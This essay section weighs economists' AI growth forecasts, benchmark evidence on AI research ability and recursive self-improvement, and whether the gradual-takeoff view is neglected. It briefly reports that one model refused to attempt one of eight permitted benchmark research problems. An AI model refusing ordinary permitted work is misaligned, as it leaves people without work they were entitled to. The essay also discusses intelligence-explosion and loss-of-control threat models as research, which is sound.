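But some forecasts were well above the medians. A quarter of the economists see at least a 10 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, growth will reach 10 percent a year in the late 2040s. A quarter of the AI experts gave 10 percent or more as their central forecast for growth in that scenario.

The economists' growth forecasts would rise only slightly if they expected stronger AI. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2020s were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate and 3.3 percent in the rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities they gave the scenarios yields 2.5 percent, the same as their overall forecast. If they raised the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and reduced the other two in proportion, the weighted average would rise to only 2.8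 percent.

A second survey supports this calculation. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its 54 economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20 percent, twice the median in the main survey. Yet their overall growth forecast for the late 2020s matched the main survey's 2.5 percent, and their forecast for the late 2040s was only half a point higher, at 3.0 percent. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 5.5 percent among the panel's 51 computer scientists and 4.0 percent among the economists.

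### The economists' reasons

In their written explanations, the economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one economist wrote. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, climate change and political instability to cancel out some of the gains. A third group pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and to the years it takes to build a data centre. Some added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

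Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect on growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, at least 14 years after the rapid scenario's AI arrives. In that scenario, the economists expected generative AI to assist with 62 percent of American working hours by 2050. So they foresee wide use of very capable AI, but growth of only 3.5 percent. Ageing and trade wars don't explain this modest forecast either, because they would reduce growth in every scenario. Bottlenecks like those Cowen and Charles Jones describe probably explain most of it.

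Some economists forecast low growth for reasons other than doubt about AI. One wrote that in the rapid scenario people might lose control of AI, which could destroy most of civilization and reduce growth to zero. Others thought many people would stop working, and output may grow more slowly with fewer workers. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025.

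The fifth of the survey's participants with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to stress science. They expected AI to produce breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the other problems. Many of the more cautious economists agreed that AI could matter most in research, and one called faster innovation a potential "game changer". The two groups disagree more about how soon discoveries will raise output than about whether AI will make them.

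### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham, who has collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth, argued in 2025 that people disagree about these forecasts mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this claim.

Two economists can forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or because they disagree about its economic effects. Suppose both expect growth of 8 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent, they expect average growth of 4.4 and 2.6 percent, even though they agree about its economic effects. Their forecasts would also differ if both gave rapid progress a 10 percent chance, but one thought it would bring growth of 8 percent and the other 3 percent.

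Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts and split the total variance in forecast growth for 2025–2029 by source. About 84 percent came from the economists' own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

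This seems right for these economists, but it doesn't refute Cunningham's claim about the wider debate. If everyone thinks rapid AI adds about a percentage point to growth, even a large disagreement about its likelihood hardly affects their forecasts. The same disagreement would matter far more among people who expect rapid AI to bring growth of 30 percent. The calculation also capped growth at 10 percent to stop a few extreme answers from dominating, which leaves out much of the disagreement about explosive growth. And two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may be picturing quite different machines, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge.

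### The missing years

The survey's first growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, but its scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. The 3.3 percent figure therefore covers years before AI reaches the level described in the rapid scenario, so it is unsurprising that the figure looks ordinary.

The second forecast covers only 2045 to 2049, and nobody had to give a figure for the 15 years between it and the first. The economy could grow by 10 percent a year throughout the 2030s, becoming 2.6 times as large, and the economists' median would still be correct if growth slowed to 3.5 percent by the late 2040s. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a critique by a superforecaster who took part, quotes an economist who made almost this point. The economist wrote that growth would be fastest while industries were adopting AI and would fall once they had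 finished, so the forecast depends heavily on when that happens. Most of the written explanations describe lasting obstacles, not a boom that is already over, so the expectation of an earlier boom probably accounts for only a few of the low forecasts.

The scenarios also didn't specify what AI does after 2030. An AI that outperforms people at most tasks has only passed the starting point of Bostrom's takeoff, so the rapid scenario doesn't have to include the rest. A participant could accept the rapid scenario for 2030 and assume that progress then stopped. The superforecaster who writes Bayesian Investor suspects that many people did something like this to avoid making strange predictions.

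Someone can expect AI capability to explode and still doubt that GDP growth will reach double digits, as Moll and Imas do, so a GDP forecast could not show whether economists reject an intelligence explosion, even with better dates. The survey is good evidence that economists doubt the explosive growth Hanson expects, but weak evidence of what they think about the intelligence explosion Bostrom described.

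### What AI can do and what it actually does

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, arrive at much faster growth than the surveyed economists do, from what looks like weaker AI. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth rises to 15 percent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical work, yet the economists forecast growth less than a quarter as high.

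Korinek and colleagues specify how much work AI does, whereas Karger and colleagues specify how much it could do. That difference accounts for most of the gap between forecasts of capability and forecasts of growth. An economist could accept Korinek's model and still forecast 3.5 percent growth by assuming that employers will leave most of AI's abilities unused for decades. Korinek and colleagues present 15 percent as the result of one set of assumptions, not as a prediction.

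The superforecaster who writes Bayesian Investor doubts that AI's abilities would go unused for so long. An old company may need decades to reorganize around AI, but a new one run mostly by AIs would have nothing to reorganize and could drive the old one out of business. On this view, very capable AI speeds up its own adoption, so the history of electricity is a poor guide. This is the best objection to the economists' main reason, though it applies less to hospitals, power plants and other businesses that need permits, land and equipment before they can open.

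The same forecaster predicted growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, and gave a 10 percent chance that growth would be below 11 percent. Over twenty years, growth of 32 percent a year would make the economy about 260 times as large, while 3.5 percent would double it.

### Who didn't answer

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 of them, or 3 percent, completed the survey. Some later failed the checks on their qualifications. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and had fewer publications in top journals. Adjusting the results for experience and continent made little difference. Karger and colleagues could not adjust for differences in views about AI between the economists who took part and those who did not.

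Sixty-four economists answered the question about the late 2040s. With a sample of that size, chance could have moved the median growth forecast for the rapid scenario to about 3 or 4 percent, but not to 10 or 30 percent. A majority of economists could still expect explosive growth, but only if those who didn't answer had very different views from those who did.

The sample of AI company staff is less convincing. The critique on Bayesian Investor points out that only 30 of roughly 2,200 invited industry professionals took part, and suggests that those who expected the least from AI may have been the most willing to spare the time. Some people in the industry expect much more. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has talked of 10 to 15 percent growth a year, and that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

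Showing participants a graph of past growth may also have lowered their forecasts. Karger and colleagues concede that it may have kept answers too close to historical rates. The graph can't explain why economists and computer scientists on the same panel gave different forecasts, unless economists also rely more on history than computer scientists do.

### Other polls in 2025 and 2026

Other polls have asked vaguer questions. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 Clark Center poll that asked leading American economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Most agreed that it would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

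In October 2026 the Financial Times published a poll of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. As 冷眸 reports in Chinese, 54 percent expected AI to significantly raise growth and productivity in many or nearly all of the G20 economies within ten years. Most didn't expect AI to cause lasting mass unemployment. An extra half point of growth a year could count as a significant gain, so both Cowen and someone who expects growth of 20 percent could agree with the 54 percent.

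Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) covers a poll of macroeconomists dated 30 November, after most of the autumn's AI results, and describes their forecasts as continued growth with little risk of a recession soon. The economists most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and saw a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause. They seem to regard AI as an investment boom that might end badly. The poll mostly covers the next few years, though, and doesn't show what they expect from much stronger AI.

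None of these polls repeats the detailed questions from the winter of 2025–26, so nobody knows how economists would answer them now. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a partial update from April and May 2026. Its members rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rating rose only slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06, and that they gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 9 or 10. Economists made up only about a quarter of the panel's experts earlier in the year, and the survey took place before the mathematical results of the autumn.

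### Economists who think their colleagues are too cautious

Some economists think their profession overlooks something important about AI. Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics who considers AI an extinction risk, says his colleagues typically assume that AI will always be a tool in people's hands, and that their mental models allow only for "slow and gradual effects". He also objects to the standard division of the economy into capital and labour, which puts machines that think in the same category as all other machines. He would divide it into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, whether in a brain or a computer. In that framework, AI can replace human thinking as well as assist it.

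Growiec's description fits some of the survey's answers. The median economist expects unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050 even if AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030. That forecast makes sense if people move into new jobs, retire early or keep their jobs by law, but it would be hard to defend if AI could do the new jobs too. At least some economists have considered such a machine. Moll and Imas derive explosive growth from a standard textbook model, then explain why they doubt its assumptions.

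Moll and Imas also suggest that many people at AI companies disagree with them because people who see AI transform their own work may assume that the rest of the economy will change just as quickly. Growiec, on one side, and Moll and Imas, on the other, accuse each other's side of generalizing from what it knows best, and both could be right. Economists have studied many technologies that spread slowly, but none that could do most of their own work. AI researchers have seen one industry change very fast, but that industry has few of the physical and legal obstacles found elsewhere.

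## What measured AI progress shows so far

Tests of AI systems can show whether the expectations people report in surveys are coming true. If an intelligence explosion were under way, the test results should differ in several ways from those of gradual progress.

| | Explosion under way | Gradual view |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Each doubling of capability takes less time than the last | A fairly steady rate, with jumps on single tests |
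| Self-improvement | AI adds so much to research that progress speeds up without more people or chips | AI helps, but people, chips and experiments still set the pace |
| Locality | The leader pulls further ahead | Rivals stay within months of one another |

Since Bostrom expects ordinary progress before crossover, steady progress today is weak evidence against an explosion later.

### Speed

In 2026, scores rose most sharply on ARC-AGI-3, the third of François Chollet's puzzle tests. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

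But a percentage score makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model starts with a 1 percent chance of solving each puzzle in a test, and its odds double every month. It scores about 14 percent after four months, 39 percent after six and 72 percent after eight. Most of the rise comes in the last four months, although the odds improve at the same rate all along. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore reflect fast but steady improvement.

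Chollet's series of puzzle tests gives better evidence of acceleration. Models took about five years to reach a high score on the first version, at most 20 months to reach one on the second, and eight months to reach 70 percent on the third. Some of the speedup comes from increased effort, since AI companies paid much less attention to the puzzles in 2019 than they do now.

METR's measurements cover a longer period and a more practical skill. It times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes about half the time. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. At that pace, it would have reached six or seven hours by November 2026. Models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more, so the trend has at least continued and probably steepened.

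A single increase in the growth rate is far from an explosion, which would require the doubling time to keep falling. If the doubling time drops from seven months to four, task length grows eightfold a year instead of a little over threefold, and then continues at that new rate. Extra money and chips could produce such a change on their own.

AI progress in 2025 mostly matched the expectations of people who thought it would be fast. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts for that year from a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website. Most respondents were junior people with some experience in AI, and half of all respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

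| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Of these results, only the one in cybersecurity would have surprised someone who extended the existing trends. Forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored about as well that year as those who expected it sooner.

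AI then improved much more in mathematics. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on the hard mathematics test in the table from 2 percent to 24 percent. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

A single proof doesn't show how fast AI is improving, because even a system that improves steadily will suddenly solve a famous problem once its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty. But the progress made in two years is hard to reconcile with the century or more that Hanson and Ng allowed, though the gradual view doesn't depend on such long timescales.

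### How well AI chooses experiments

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI, so the dispute is about how much they add. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one of the harder parts to automate, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from the last one.

The test uses eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, that were written for it and kept secret so that no model could have learned the answers. The model being tested describes an experiment in words rather than writing code. A second AI system carries out the experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the first model reads the report and plans the next experiment. Because the second system is the same in every run, better results come from the first model's choice of experiments. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed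 time.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard. If that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3, though it refused to attempt one of the eight problems. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and since then it has doubled about every three months, with a range of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

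This is the clearest acceleration anyone has measured in AI's ability to do AI research. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores regardless of how much chip time a model had used, and these doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in the trend.

Both results can be true because the last improvements to a solution are the slowest. Suppose an expert's score rises by a tenth of its 40-hour value each time the chip time doubles. A model that scores 10 percent above the expert's 40-hour score has then matched 80 hours of the expert's work, and a model 20 percent above has matched 160, so each extra 10 percent doubles the multiplier. If final scores double every 14.6 months, the multiplier's growth accelerates even though the scores improve at a steady rate. The multiplier doubles five times in the 14.6 months a model takes to go from half the expert's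 score to the full score, and ten times in the next 14.6 months, as the model reaches twice the expert's score.

Something like this may explain part of the break, but the acceleration would still matter. For a company short of chips, a researcher who needs half as many chip hours for each result is as valuable as a second chip. The next year should show whether the new rate lasts. If it does, the best model in autumn 2027 will have a multiplier of about 37, compared with about 4 at the old rate.

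Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a model sort 540 of the final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that didn't already exist in the research literature. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs also found none. The human experts' submissions had no new components either. Of these, 20 percent were tuned versions of known recipes, 72 percent were new combinations of known parts, and 8 percent were known parts with some structural change.

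That weakens an argument on Hanson's side. If most progress consists of many small improvements, as he says, a system that can make only small improvements can still do most of the research. People who think progress depends on rare deep ideas have more reason to doubt that today's models could sustain an intelligence explosion.

In some respects, the test problems are easier for a machine than real research. A model can check its score within minutes, whereas researchers at a company often have to invent their own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The lower figure is also unfair to the model because the experts could see the scoring method. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best people measured how much results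 varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

The model was much cheaper, however. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, including salary. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run the model 32 times and keep the best result.

Extra thinking also seems to save some chip time. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it got about 1.4 times as much out of each hour on the chip, but cost 53 percent more. The range of uncertainty includes no gain. If the effect is real, it suggests that research labour can replace some computing power.

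### How well AI chooses problems

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model a problem to solve. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on, and models seem weaker at that.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They often found a field's general direction but had more difficulty turning it into the specific approaches that people pursued. Adding more agents helped at first, but the gains levelled off well below the human standard, even in groups up to 17 times as large. Newer models did no better, and those trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later ones.

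Anthropic tested a related skill in August 2026, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models had to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model picked it 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice about 77 percent of the time.

Both tests use human opinion as the answer key, so an agent that proposed something better than anyone in the field had thought of would lose marks. The results therefore show that models choose differently from researchers. This is some evidence that they choose worse, but it is much less direct than a comparison of finished results.

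The difference greatly affects forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling into the AI Futures Model, a widely used simulation of how AI might automate its own development. The chance that better research judgement alone would set off runaway AI progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments, which *IdeaTaste* gives reason to doubt.

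### Is the whole loop speeding up?

A company with excellent AI researchers could still make progress at the same rate as before if something else held it back. The closest thing to a measurement of the whole process is a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They found that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

Their threshold uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Each point has to make research about 17 percent more productive for progress to be self-sustaining. They estimate from the speed-ups people have reported that each point now adds about 9 percent.

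That estimate left out research judgement, so Jaffe and Sherburn added it. With that change, the loop would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. The share spent on people therefore makes a large difference, much as the weak-link economists would expect.

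Google DeepMind has gone further than its competitors in crediting self-improvement for a specific advance. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems now help to design new models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find faults. Radar Digital adds in *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* that AI agents control part of the computing power Google uses to develop the next versions of Gemini.

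This statement comes from someone in a position to know. Half a year earlier, Hassabis had described only "soft" self-improvement. Agents that decide how to use some of the company's computing power have taken over part of the work of managers and senior researchers.

But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much of the gain came from AI, and there is no version of Gemini 4 developed without AI help to compare against. The release schedule is poor evidence. Google launched four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November. According to Faisal, they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are closer to four sizes of one product than to four generations. Google had also postponed Gemini 4 twice by August, so some of the work released in autumn was originally due earlier.

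Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs by itself, and said Google would always keep people overseeing it. His statement supports the claim that AI improves AI, which experts who expect gradual progress also accept. It would support an intelligence explosion only if the next models arrived even faster, with larger gains, and without a matching increase in chips.

The arrival of superintelligence wouldn't by itself prove that an intelligence explosion had happened. In his essay for the DeepMind Institute that November, Genewein discusses recursive self-improvement alongside three other routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among many AI agents. A company could follow any of these three with human researchers in charge throughout. To judge whether Bostrom was right, one would have to look at what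 caused the progress as well as how far it went.

Investors and companies are acting as though AI might become able to improve itself. Axios reported in August that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. The move shows where the companies expect the next gains, though companies have also spent heavily on ideas that failed.

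### The gaps between laboratories

If self-improvement gave one company a lasting advantage, its lead should be growing. The evidence in public suggests that it isn't.

In the closest race so far, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture within hours of each other, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). The conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, is roughly that some formulas that are easy to describe take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to calculate. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades, so the timing of the two proofs suggests that the companies' systems reached the necessary ability at around the same time.

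The posting dates may make the discoveries look closer together than they were. A company that hears of a rival's proof has a strong reason to publish its own immediately, even one it has been checking for weeks. But even a gap of several weeks would be small in a contest that Bostrom thought one project might win outright.

Product tests show similar results. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 in November, compared with 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models' ranking can change from one test to another.

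Google is a better test of whether leads last, because it fell behind and then recovered. Xiao Yuan (2026) reported in August, in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, that the Gemini models Google released in May and July didn't clearly match those of Anthropic or OpenAI and were weaker than the best Chinese models from Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because both releases belonged to Google's cheaper Flash line. By November, Google was back among the leaders with Gemini 4. If its rivals had been pulling away through self-improvement, Google should have been further behind in November than in August.

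People carry ideas between companies too. Xiao Yuan reports that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, left with three other leading researchers, including Oriol Vinyals, to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, and Google's cloud business supplies its computers. Weng's move to OpenAI is another example. Hanson argued that innovations leak, and the people who know most about automating research seem to change employers as readily as others in the industry.

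The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leaders. Three of the Chinese models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, weren't at the frontier when they came out. But the same lag puts a follower further behind in capability as progress speeds up. At the doubling time before December 2025, a laboratory six months behind would have been about 26 percent less efficient at choosing experiments, compared with 75 percent at the newer rate.

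The main weakness of this evidence is that it doesn't cover unreleased models. The leading companies have stronger systems than the ones they sell, and half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep their best research models for themselves. A company could therefore be well ahead of its competitors even if its public models are no better than theirs.

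That could have happened already only if one company's hidden lead were much larger than the others'. If each company holds back a model a few months better than its product, their ranking stays roughly the same. Mathematical results can reveal hidden abilities, because a company can publish a proof without releasing the system that found it. The rival proofs suggest that the two companies' private abilities were similar at the time, but they don't show what either company will be able to hide next year.

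Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika of Google argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that the next intelligence explosion will be social, as were the great transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture. They suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model can. This non-local explosion is close to Hanson's picture of intelligence as spread across a large system. But a society of agents can run in one company's data centres, and a million copies of Claude or Gemini would have one owner, unlike the economy that Hanson and Vinding describe.

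### The economy

The US economy shows little sign of upheaval. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's December report. In his 2026 talks, Cowen still treated about 2 percent as the normal rate of economic growth. The clearest effect on work is among the young. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

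These figures show that explosive growth hasn't begun. They are a poor measure of what AI can do, because most of the economy hasn't yet reorganized around the models of 2025, let alone those of November 2026.

AI companies' revenue can grow very fast and still be tiny relative to the economy. Epoch AI estimates that the annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey, who were unusually optimistic about AI, had expected $16 billion. Yet the increase was less than 0.1 percent of the US economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would reach about $146 billion at the end of 2026, $700 billion a year later and $3.4 trillion at the end of 2028, more than a tenth of the present US economy. Growth that fast probably can't last, but even if it did,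 it would have been almost invisible in the national accounts three years earlier.

Science shows the same delay on a smaller scale. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Hawkins's argument about experience would predict this. The finding also means that discoveries that depend on physical tests will lag behind those that a computer can check.

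The lack of a sharp rise in economic growth, which critics of the intelligence explosion often cite in their favour, counts against one version of the gradual view. Christiano expected world output to double over four years before AI became overwhelmingly capable, which would give warning. There is no sign of such a doubling, though AI can now prove theorems that the best mathematicians failed to prove for generations. If AI became vastly more capable within the next year or two, that warning would not have come, and Yudkowsky would have been right to object that ability can rise a long way without much effect on output.

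### Which parts of the gradual view have held up

The claim that has held up best is that there will be no local explosion, in which one project quickly pulls far ahead of the rest. Several companies have systems of similar ability, Google caught up after falling behind, and nobody has shown evidence of a hidden lead large enough to matter. The claim is less certain for the future, because the evidence depends on companies continuing to publish and sell what they build.

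The more cautious critics were right that AI would help with AI research long before it could take over the work. Models still seem worse than people at deciding what to study, and the best estimate of the whole self-improvement loop puts it below the point where progress would sustain itself. But one model used chips more than twice as efficiently as the best expert it competed against, at about a thirtieth of the cost, which counts against the argument that experimental judgement would remain a human speciality.

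The evidence challenges the gradual view most on speed. Task lengths, the time models take to master a new ARC-AGI test, and the multiplier in *TasteVal* all suggest that progress is faster than it was two years ago. The final scores in *TasteVal* don't suggest this, and no measure yet shows doubling times that keep getting shorter. A steady rate could still explain most of the record, but it would have to be much faster than Hanson or Ng had in mind. At a doubling every three months, a gradual rise is a 16-fold increase in a year.

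## Whether the gradual view is neglected, and why

Surveys measure how many experts doubt an intelligence explosion, but not how often people hear their reasons. Magnus Vinding thinks people hear them too rarely. In a reading list published in December 2017 and last updated in November 2023, he complained of a "great asymmetry" between the attention people pay to arguments for a sudden takeoff and to the replies. People who expect a sudden takeoff write whole books about it, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Those who doubt it tend to think other subjects matter more, so they write their books about those and only an essay or a few blog posts about takeoff.

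Vinding's list has about a hundred entries from some three dozen authors, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, so the doubts aren't hard to find. But 39 of the entries are by or about the economist Robin Hanson. Vinding adds that he doesn't agree with everything on the list, and that some of Pinker's arguments are bad enough to make the doubters look ignorant. He also says that some people on it consider a sudden takeoff less likely than something else, but not extremely unlikely. Paul Christiano, for example, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Counting the names would therefore overstate how many people reject an explosion.

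Vinding wrote that there seemed to be no book making the opposite case to Bostrom's. He had published one himself the year before, *Reflections on Intelligence*, so he presumably meant a book with a large readership. By that standard, almost any position would look neglected next to Bostrom's. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Bostrom's book was a New York Times bestseller, led to a New Yorker profile of him, and was endorsed by Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel.

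Hanson (2017) made a more specific complaint in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. He wrote that AI risk had become "something of an industry" but that almost nobody in it was still discussing how likely a local explosion was. He thought even Bostrom's book mostly assumed one. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) said that the conversation had grown much larger and that he no longer seemed to be part of it. His account is better evidence of neglect than a count of books, because it concerns the people who worked on the subject and had most reason to answer him. But Hanson is not a neutral witness, and some people did engage with him. Christiano took up some of his arguments in 2018, and AI Impacts interviewed him at length in 2019.

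### The opposite complaint

After Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking warned about AI, several articles replied that real AI researchers weren't worried. In 2015 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who now writes Astral Codex Ten, complained that these articles kept quoting the same few people, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and didn't mention that other researchers disagreed.

He responded with his own list, which included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Some people on the list expected an intelligence explosion as well as danger. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped develop modern neural networks, had written that one would come within decades if trends continued.

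Alexander also thought the articles exaggerated the quarrel. As he saw it, both sides agreed that AI was nowhere near human level, that nobody should ban research, and that a few people should start working on safety. They disagreed about whether people could deal with problems as they came up, or whether a sudden takeoff would leave no time to do so. He suspected that most researchers who had given an opinion hadn't thought about the second possibility.

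Alexander's complaint rests on a handful of articles, but it is compatible with Vinding's. Ng and LeCun got into the news by saying that superintelligence was too remote to worry about. The arguments Vinding wanted people to read, about how fast and how locally it would happen, stayed mostly on blogs. This was unlucky for the gradual view, because the sceptics' most publicised argument has held up worst.

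### Have the books caught up?

The best-known doubters today are probably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who worked together at Princeton. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* was a bestseller, according to Watters's *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). It is mainly about what current AI can't do and the dangers of using it to predict people's behavior, so it only partly fills the gap Vinding described.

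Their next project, the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, is much closer to what he wanted. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, and its subtitle presents it as an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that AI helps or harms people only when someone uses it, and that people can intervene at each of the many steps between a more capable model and an effect on society. They think this would remain true even if AI started improving itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. Cowen's argument about slow institutions is similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor also think some of those limits are worth keeping.

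The reaction surprised them. They wrote that the essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done. Narayanan's university page, *Arvind Narayanan*, lists in-depth coverage by the Economist, the New Yorker, MIT Technology Review and, several times, the New York Times. He says their newsletter has more than 90,000 readers. In July 2026 he gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest meetings.

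In May 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also gave the essay equal billing with its main rival, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems that write code set off an intelligence explosion within about two years. The group held a debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. dkalish, who summarized the debate in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thought that many policymakers in Washington already saw AI much as Kapoor did. But Prospect magazine called the essay important but "much less hyped" than the predictions it was answering.

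Other books have appeared on both sides. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks the futures that technology billionaires promise, including superintelligence and the settlement of space. Vinding published a new edition of *Reflections on Intelligence* in 2024. But Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* that year, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

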